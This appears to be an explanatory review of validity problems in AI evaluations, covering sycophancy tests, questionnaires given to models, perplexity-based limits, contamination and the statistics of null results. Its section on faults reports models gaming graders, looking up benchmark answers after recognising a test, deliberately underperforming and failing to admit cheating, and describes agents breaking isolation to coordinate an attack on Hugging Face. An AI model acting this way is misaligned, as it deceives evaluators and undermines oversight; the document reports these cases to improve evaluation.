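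A scope test checks whether a model values a larger benefit at least as much as a smaller benefit included in it. The models almost always passed when the policies differed in how much they improved water quality, but they failed more often when the policies differed in the area they covered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaning the whole region less than cleaning the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons, while the two newest models passed every comparison that could be scored. Willingness to pay did not fall as income rose in any of 69 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because many values were above the $3,000 maximum and some comparisons passed by default.

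Passing all these tests shows only that a model's answers are consistent with one another. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's values were about four times the average from the human survey, and GPT-5.6 Terra's were about six times the average. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. They also didn't swap the order of the yes and no options, so a tendency to choose the option in a particular position might explain why some models voted yes at almost any price.

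The approach suits sycophancy well, because people can predict what should affect it without knowing how sycophantic any model really is. A sycophantic model should give in more often when the user claims to be an expert or objects a second time, and it shouldn't matter whether the user's name is Anna or Maria.

### Giving models human questionnaires

Another way to measure a model's character is to give it a questionnaire written for people. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025) adapts the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a set of 567 true-or-false statements that is among the most heavily researched tests of personality and mental illness. It uses 15 of the MMPI's scales, including depression, anger and cynicism, along with some that detect careless or insincere answers.

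Vasiliuk and colleagues gave each model 100 short descriptions of invented people and had it answer the MMPI as each one. They then added a sentence that pushed the person towards or away from a trait, at one of three strengths. For depression, the strongest version described someone with a negative view of their own prospects and abilities. In large models trained to follow instructions, scores moved in the intended direction 98% to 100% of the time for strong pushes towards a trait and 95% to 97% for strong pushes away from it. Most models also had a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8, similar to people's. The researchers conclude that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models.

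This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The added sentences are positive controls, which show that a model can read a description of a gloomy person and answer as that person would. A good actor could do the same without being depressed. The result supports using the scales to measure how well models play a role, and *MindShift* also uses them this way as a benchmark. It provides little evidence about what a model is like without an assigned role.

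The scales for detecting bad answers led the researchers to exclude one model, Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" to 96% of the statements. If they had kept it, its scores would have reflected how many statements on each scale count "true" towards the trait.

Vasiliuk and colleagues do compare the scales with some measures outside the questionnaire. Higher defensiveness scores went with longer replies, and higher depression scores with more variable ones. But it's hard to see why anyone would have predicted the second pattern from the meaning of depression.

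A more direct check is to ask a model what it would do and then see whether it does. The survey on water quality came close to this. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked four of the models to name the highest tax a household on $100,000 should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5's typical answers ran from $575 to $1,650 a year, and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Yet both nearly always voted yes to a $3,000 tax for a household with a lower income. Letting Haiku reason before it named a figure also multiplied its answers by 2.8.

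So these two models' stated limits failed to predict their own votes. The evidence is narrow, since it covers two small, older models and one topic, and a survey vote is still only words. But the contradiction is large, and someone who had seen only the stated limits would have thought both models quite sensible about money. A model's description of itself as hard to talk out of a correct answer might predict its behaviour no better.

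### Predicting behaviour in use

Most readers care mainly about whether a score predicts how the model behaves when people use it. Suppose the makers of the invented test obtain 300 real conversations in which a user objected to a correct answer without giving a reason, and the model dropped its answer in 36 of them, or 12%. The test's 20% would then overestimate the rate in real use, perhaps because real users object less bluntly or ask about facts the model knows better. The test could still rank models correctly, but the makers would need conversations from several models to check.

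A weak correlation with real use doesn't always mean that the test is invalid, because errors in either measure pull the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

The rates from real use may have a reliability of only 0.5 because some models have few suitable conversations. If the test has a reliability of 0.9 and the true correlation is 0.8, the makers would then expect to see a correlation of about 0.54. They should therefore estimate both reliabilities before they give up on the test.

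*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire in which people who have just used a chatbot rate ten statements about its accuracy, sources, logic and so on. In 386 ratings by 193 people, the answers were internally consistent (alpha = .87). But Müller and colleagues are unusually clear that the scale measures how reliable people judge a system to be, and that nobody has yet compared the scores with an objective measure of hallucination (a language model's confident false statements). The scale's name probably suggests to most people that it measures how often a system makes things up, but a persuasive chatbot with many errors could get a good score.

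### Comparing languages and model families

Measurement invariance means that a score depends on the construct in the same way in every group. In symbols, for any score *s*, level of the construct *θ* and group *g*,

P(*s* | *θ*, *g*) = P(*s* | *θ*)

If this fails, two equally sycophantic models can get different scores because one took the test in Finnish or came from a different company.

Suppose the model in the invented test drops 20% of its answers in English and 32% in Finnish. It may be more sycophantic in Finnish. The translated objection may also sound harsher, or the model may be less sure of facts in a language it saw less of in training. The neutral request helps to separate these explanations. If the model drops 10% of its answers after "Please check your answer" in English and 22% after the Finnish version, the objection adds 10 points in both languages, and the model's uncertainty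 probably explains most of the difference. If the neutral rates are both 10%, the makers should ask Finnish speakers how rude the objection sounds before drawing any conclusions about the model.

Single questions can also work differently for different groups of models. To find such questions, the makers could match models from two families on their total scores and then compare the families on each question. If one family does far worse on the sport questions than its total scores suggest, those questions may be testing what its developer put in the training data. The comparison requires a fair number of models in each family, which few evaluators have.

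The MMPI results show how a familiar scale can mislead when it is applied to a new group. Psychologists convert raw MMPI scores so that the average person gets 50 and each standard deviation is worth 10 points. Because models' averages differ so much from people's, Vasiliuk and colleagues instead used averages from 41 language models, and many of the models' answers came from the gloomy or angry characters in the experiment. A depression score of 70 is therefore high relative to those answers and doesn't mean what it would for a patient.

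### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits on AI

In late 2026, AI companies began to argue about validity in public. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a common measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The measure is how badly they predict text that they haven't seen:

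log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*]

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. Researchers also call this the pretraining loss. Lower is better. A loss of 0.90 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and expects current ways of auditing models to work less well there. Developers would therefore commit not to cross agreed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI better. *OpenAI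 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called on 30 November for limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up.

There is a good case for loss as a measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and partly agreed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and publishes Anthropic's own figures.

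Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and carry out tasks by trial and reward. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) lists figures from Anthropic in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. A limit could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica says, has its own alignment problems.

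The index comes from one side of the argument, but an outside analysis using a different index supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap gave companies a reason to look for improvements elsewhere, and adds that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

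Perplexity also fails the test of invariance if developers compare it per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,170 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.90. If the other company's software splits it into 1,700, its model has a loss of 0.69 and seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic does use many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Developers can fix this fairly simply by measuring the same text and dividing by its length in characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made a similar adjustment.

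Even OpenAI's own curve needs careful interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text during that time. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful, mainly for comparing models within one family.

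OpenAI's proposal is stronger than some of these criticisms suggest, because it never relied on perplexity alone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that Pachocki's essay already concedes that companies are hard to compare and that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. The two companies mostly agree on what loss measures, but disagree about whether it is good enough for this use. On the evidence so far, loss tracks pretraining well within one company but needs to be used with a measure of the finished model.

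A binding limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. A model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, but prefer other ways of slowing development.

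## Finding faults that arise because the subject is an AI model

Language models are trained on much of the public internet, which may include the questions used to test them, whereas people who take a psychological test have rarely seen its questions beforehand. Their performance also depends heavily on the prompts and tools that evaluators give them, and some models have tried to trick the programs that score them. These differences lead to five faults that the checks described so far can easily miss.

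| Fault | Usual effect on a test of ability | Usual effect on the invented test's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the model trained on the items | Too high | Too low, if the training data showed an assistant keeping its answers |
| Weak elicitation: the evaluators did too little to bring out what the model can do | Too low | Too low, if the claim covers persistent users |
| Test recognition: the model behaves differently because it detects a test | Either way | Too low |
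| Deliberate underperformance: the model does worse than it can | Too low | Little effect, because the test uses only questions that the model answered correctly |
| Exploitation of the scoring: the model gets credit without doing the task | Too high | Too low, if the grader passes replies that only sound firm |

### Contamination

The most direct check for contamination is to ask a model for details of a test item that it would be unlikely to know unless it had seen the item before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated version of this check. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass.

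OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, adapting its approach over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so for the clearest cases another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced specific details of some problems from memory. Given only one problem's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the problem's description and the code that fixed it.

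A success like this is strong evidence that the model saw the item in training. Training on an item can help even a model that can't recite it, so a failure is only weak evidence that the model didn't see it. The check also doesn't show how many points the model gained from seeing the item.

A model can also find the answers during a test. In late 2025, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found that agents with internet access had sometimes looked up solutions. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. Because this can happen even when the test items are newer than the model, evaluators need to check the logs as well as the training dates.

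Benchmark makers often add a canary string, a unique piece of text, to their files so that developers can search for it when they filter training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), warns that it is generally hard to keep anything public out of training sets. It recommends withholding some items to use as a control. It is unclear how many to withhold, but ISED thinks it would have to be a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, because developers could use the released items to generate similar training material.

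Suppose the makers of the invented test had put their 200 items online before the model finished training. The model gives way on 40 of them, or 20%. The makers then try 100 new items that nobody has published, and it gives way on 31. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/200 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) = 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. The gap is therefore 11 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 21.6. Contamination would produce a gap in this direction if the training data included the public items along with replies that held firm. But the evidence is thin. If the model had given way on just one fewer of the new items, the interval would have included zero.

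The new items may also be harder. If they ask about more obscure facts, the model will be less sure of its answers and give way more often. The makers could test this with an older model that finished training before they published anything. Suppose it gives way on 22% of the public items and 24% of the new ones. Difficulty would seem to explain about 2 of the 11 points and leave 9 unexplained. But if the two models' results are independent, the interval for those 9 points runs from about −6 to 24. The makers would need roughly 900 new items, rather than 100, for the interval to exclude zero.

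A better plan is to draw all 300 items from the same bank and randomly choose 100 to keep private. The private items could then be harder only by chance, which the original interval already accounts for.

Evaluators can also have an independent body hold the test items. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data the developers never see. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, all in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Researchers and domain experts can contribute datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, and NIST plans to add language tasks later.

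The programme is a sensible response to contamination, but for now it covers few of the abilities that people argue about, and developers can decline to take part. Hiding the items also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys for errors.

### Weak elicitation

A model may have an ability that doesn't appear with the first prompt an evaluator tries. It may refuse, misunderstand the task or lack a tool it needs, and its score will then be too low. This can also bias a comparison between models. If a developer spends weeks finding good prompts for its own model and only an afternoon finding them for a rival's, the rival's score may be too low.

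Using the same prompt for every model doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair, because the prompt may suit one model and not another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring responses the same way, but says that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to measure the most each model can do. It also asks evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how the score changed, so that readers can judge whether the final set-up was a fair test.

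Evaluators can check for weak elicitation by adding effort in steps and seeing whether the score is still changing. Suppose the makers of the invented test want to make a claim about how the model responds to persistent users. They let the user object up to four times, and the total number of dropped answers rises from 40 after one objection to 58 after two, 64 after three and 65 after four. A fifth objection would probably add little. But this levelling off applies only to repeated objections. The model might still change many more answers if the user named a wrong answer.

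Elicitation can also push a score too high, which is why evaluators need the separate tuning items described earlier.

### Recognition that a test is under way

Test items often look artificial, and a model that detects this may respond differently. It is likely to behave better on a safety test than it would with users, and it can score higher on a test of ability. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes Anthropic's finding in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then found the answers online.

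Comparing a model's behaviour on the test with its behaviour in ordinary use is a natural way to check whether it recognises the test. In the 300 real conversations from the previous section, the invented model dropped 12% of its correct answers, compared with 20% on the test. A model that recognises the test should drop fewer correct answers there than in real use, so this result gives no sign of recognition. It doesn't rule recognition out, because the test's blunter objections could have raised the rate by more than recognition lowered it. The test's makers could get a cleaner comparison by rewriting the items to look like real conversations while keeping the facts and the strength of the objections the same.

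Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed it is being tested. Such signs are informative, but their absence is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model hasn't noticed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

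### Deliberate underperformance

A model may score below its ability because its training or instructions have given it a reason to avoid a high score. For instance, a high score on a test of dangerous skills might lead to tighter restrictions. Unlike a low score caused by weak elicitation, a score lowered for this reason may not rise with better prompts.

A multiple-choice score far below chance is suspicious. A model that knew nothing about 100 questions with four options each would get about 25 right by guessing, and the chance of it getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000. A score of 10 therefore suggests a cause other than ignorance. The model may be choosing wrong answers deliberately, but the program that reads its answers may also be faulty, and evaluators should check the program first.

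This catches only extreme cases, since a model that held back a little would still score above chance. Evaluators can look for milder cases by comparing the model's score with its scores on closely related tasks where a high score has no consequences. An unexplained gap is a reason to investigate, although tasks that look alike to people may differ in difficulty for a model. The next section covers what a low score on a dangerous skill can establish.

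### Exploitation of the scoring

An automated grader usually checks something simpler than what the evaluators care about. For example, it may check whether a program passes its tests. A model can sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. This makes ability scores too high.

Attempts to cheat on evaluations are common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a language model to search records of cybersecurity tests for actions that were outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate at 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models were not clearly more or less likely to try.

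These rates depend heavily on the task. MIRI cites a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another benchmark. Faulty tasks may make cheating more likely. A set-up error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve, and the model taking the test tried so persistently to find a workaround that it set off a security alert.

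Successful cheating seems to be much rarer, and its effect on a score depends partly on the number of items. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified problems by satisfying the tests without properly fixing the code, which added one percentage point to its score. Several models found the same loopholes in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark. It has only 15 tasks, so each task that a model always passes through a loophole adds nearly seven points to the model's score.

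Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases, and often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. AISI therefore also has people review the records for its published results on ability. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but it treats its rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases.

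Two other studies tried to make detection more dependable. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three automated methods with human review on programming tasks. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added very little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, deliberately put shortcuts into a benchmark so that software can detect when a model uses one. This avoids the errors of human and automated judges, but it misses any other shortcuts the model uses.

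An incident in July 2026 showed how much effort agents can devote to the scoring of an evaluation. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

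METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat, and that they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

The investigation was short, it covered a period that OpenAI had defined, and motives are hard to infer from text. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Still, if METR is right about the motive, evaluators need to hide the answers and also keep agents from accessing the scorer and the logs used to check it.

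The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures cheating itself, giving the share of runs in which an agent cheated for each of 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

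Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats don't make up for having only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so differences of a few points between the best models could be due to chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for that. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which should limit contamination, though a model that recognised them as tests might still cheat less than it would in real work. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

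An evaluator can use these rates to decide how closely to check a score. A high score on an automatically graded task deserves much more scrutiny if it comes from a model that cheats in half its runs.

### Repairing, narrowing or retiring a test

Evaluators who find a fault can repair the items, narrow the claim or retire the instrument.

Repairing an evaluation makes sense when the fault is confined to items or settings that evaluators can identify. A new version of CVE-Bench, for example, closed several loopholes. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so evaluators should retest the earlier models where they can and publish the old and new scores together.

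Narrowing a claim makes sense when the scores still support a smaller one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a particular set of evaluations. The claim about scores is narrower, and it stays true even if the evaluations miss some dangers. If evaluators have already published the broader claim, they should add a correction to the original report, where its readers will see it.

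In the invented test, the makers could say that the 20% applies only to the public items and give 31% as their estimate for unpublished ones, with an interval from about 22% to 40%. If they had already published the 20%, they should give both figures in their correction and say that contamination, harder items or chance could explain the gap, without claiming that contamination has been proved.

Retiring an evaluation is the right choice when a fault affects much of it and nobody can remove the fault. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark itself in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures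 reflected the models' limitations.

OpenAI audited the 138 coding problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

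The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, some of which may have tests that accept wrong solutions.

Even so, 16.4% is a lot for a benchmark on which the best models were failing about 19% of the problems. If no model could pass the faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out, and roughly which software release had introduced it. Faulty tests were therefore lowering scores while contamination was raising them, and a six-point improvement could have come from better programming or better recall.

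OpenAI says that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The audit doesn't quite establish this, since it doesn't estimate how many points contamination added. Retiring the benchmark still seems right, and needed less evidence. Removing the 82 problems would have repaired the tests but left the contamination, and a claim about how well models solve problems they may have memorised would be of little use.

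SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, also had problems. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks and investigators reviewed them in two ways. Of these tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

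A model could still pass some of the "broken" tasks. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Incomplete tests raise scores, while overly strict tests lower them, so a reader can't correct an old score just by adding points.

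OpenAI was open about both decisions, and it deserves credit for withdrawing its own recommendation. But neither account corrects the scores that OpenAI and others had already reported. A retirement notice would be more useful if it listed the affected results and the comparisons that still hold. Evaluators who have kept the models' solutions could also rescore them using only the valid problems, though this would not remove the effect of contamination.

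## Working out what a null result shows

Evaluators often get a null result, meaning that they looked for an effect or a behaviour and didn't detect it. Three claims about such a result are easy to confuse. "We did not detect an effect" describes only the test, and it is true of every null result, however small the test. "Any effect is smaller than 3 points" is a claim about the model, and it needs enough data to rule out anything larger. No finite test can establish that "there is no effect", because a tiny effect would usually produce the same result.

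Suppose the developer of the invented model releases a new version, and the test's makers give both versions the same 200 questions. The old version drops 40 correct answers and the new one drops 38. Both drop the same 27 answers, the old version alone drops 13 others, and the new version alone drops 11. The rate of dropped answers falls by 1 percentage point with a standard error of 2.4, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5.8 points to a rise of 3.8. The makers can say that they detected no difference and that any difference is probably smaller than 6 points, but not that the versions are equally sycophantic.

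### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. At that power and the usual 5% significance threshold, it is about 2.8 standard errors, because a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the result to pass the threshold 80% of the time.

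The minimum detectable effect between the two versions is 6.9 points. If the new version really gave way 3 points less often, the makers would detect the improvement only about 23% of the time. So they should expect a null result whether or not the new version is slightly better.

Evaluators should calculate this figure before the test, while they can still add questions. Afterwards, the confidence interval better shows what the data rule out. Here it excludes a fall of 6 points, although the test had about a 30% chance of missing a true fall of that size.

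Many safety tests have low power. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight test suites, including AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. If the harmful output rate fell from 1% in one model to 0.5% in its successor, AdvBench would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. To reach 80% power, evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. These figures depend on harm rates that Kaur assumed, since developers publish few real ones.

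### Equivalence tests

To show that two models are nearly the same, evaluators first choose a margin, the largest difference they would still consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one in each direction, to check whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the evaluators can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin.

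An ordinary test starts from the assumption of no difference, so a small or noisy study tends not to reject it. An equivalence test "shifts the burden of proof", as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, by starting from the assumption that the difference is important.

If the makers choose a margin of 3 points, the two versions fail the test, because the 90% interval runs from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 3.0. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for how many items such a test needs:

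*n* = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √*d* / *m*]²

Here *m* is the margin and *d* is the share of items on which one model succeeds and the other fails. In the example, *d* is 24/200, or 12%, so the makers would need about 825 questions. A margin of 2 points would require about 1,855 questions, and halving any margin quadruples the number of questions needed. The formula assumes 80% power and a true difference of zero. If the versions differ slightly, the makers need more questions.

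Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, shrunk to make it cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance. In Singh's own experiment, two ways of compressing the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 arithmetic problems. But one version alone was right on 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone on 8.5%. Establishing equivalence within 2 points would have taken 2,730 problems. This was the most extreme of eight comparisons. The audit shows that the published evidence was too weak to establish the claims, but they may still be true.

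The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of model designs by their loss. Five pairs are equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten are with a margin of 0.03. Evaluators therefore need a reason for their margin that doesn't come from the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because the gaps between its groups of models are 30 to 48 points. It also gives results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

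*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds two conditions equivalent within 5 points, based on three runs. But 5 points is the smallest effect that would have supported a competing explanation, so the result can't rule that explanation out. The paper acknowledges this and relies more on another experiment.

### No events in *n* trials

Safety tests often produce no failures at all. If a model fails at a true rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a result this clean would have only a 5% chance:

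(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If the invented test had found no dropped answers in 200 conversations, its makers could say with 95% confidence that the model drops its answer in fewer than 3/200, or 1.5%, of conversations like these. A null result on AdvBench's 520 prompts would give an upper bound of about 0.6%.

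This assumes the grader catches every case. If it catches only a share *s* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*sn*). With a grader that catches one case in five, like the one in *Catching One in Five*, the bound for 200 clean conversations is 7.5%.

### How far a clean result should change a belief

A bound doesn't tell a reader how much to change their mind. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses, a worse one with harm rate *p*ᵤ and a better one with harm rate *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one:

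[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

The odds of the worse hypothesis after the test equal its odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the result is no evidence either way.

If a model's harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the chance of seeing no harmful responses to 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%, so the result is weak evidence for the lower rate.

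Kaur also expresses evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The table applies the method to three pairs of rates, each with 520 prompts. The last column gives the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds of the worse rate to a tenth.

| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the worse rate | At the better rate | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Prompts for a tenfold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
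| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 3.8 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.4 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 0.04 | 46,049 |

A null result is strong evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for harms with rates near 1% but far too small for rare catastrophic harms, for which developers need other kinds of evidence.

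The answer also depends on which rival hypothesis the evaluator picks. If the better hypothesis is a harm rate of zero, a clean result is certain under it, and the ratio is simply (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ. For a worse rate of 0.1%, this is 0.59 instead of 0.77, so the probability of the worse rate falls from 50% to 37% instead of 44%. The difference arises because 0.1% is easier to distinguish from zero than from 0.05% with the same data. An evaluator could make a clean result look stronger by choosing zero as the rival, so a report that gives a likelihood ratio needs to state both rates and the reason for choosing them.

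A ratio can also favor one hypothesis when neither fits well. In the table's first row, a clean result was unlikely even at the lower rate, which suggests that the true rate is lower still.

Kaur points out that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. This is easy to misread because both results favor the better hypothesis, since we would expect about five harms in 520 prompts under the worse hypothesis. At 0.1%, a single harm counts against the model and carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

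### Testing whether the prompts are independent

Clustered prompts also weaken a result with no failures, and benchmark makers often write many prompts from a few templates. If the invented test had used 40 facts in five wordings each, and the model always responded the same way to all five wordings of a fact, the 200 prompts would provide only 40 independent tests. The bound would then be about 7% instead of 1.5%, even if the model never gave way.

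A clean result can't show whether the model treats the wordings alike, because there are no failures to compare, so the makers need a model that sometimes fails. Suppose an older model gives way in 40 of the same 200 conversations, but holds firm on all five wordings for 26 of the 40 facts, with most of its failures on a few of the others. If its failures were independent, it would hold firm on all five wordings for only about 13 facts (40 × 0.8⁵).

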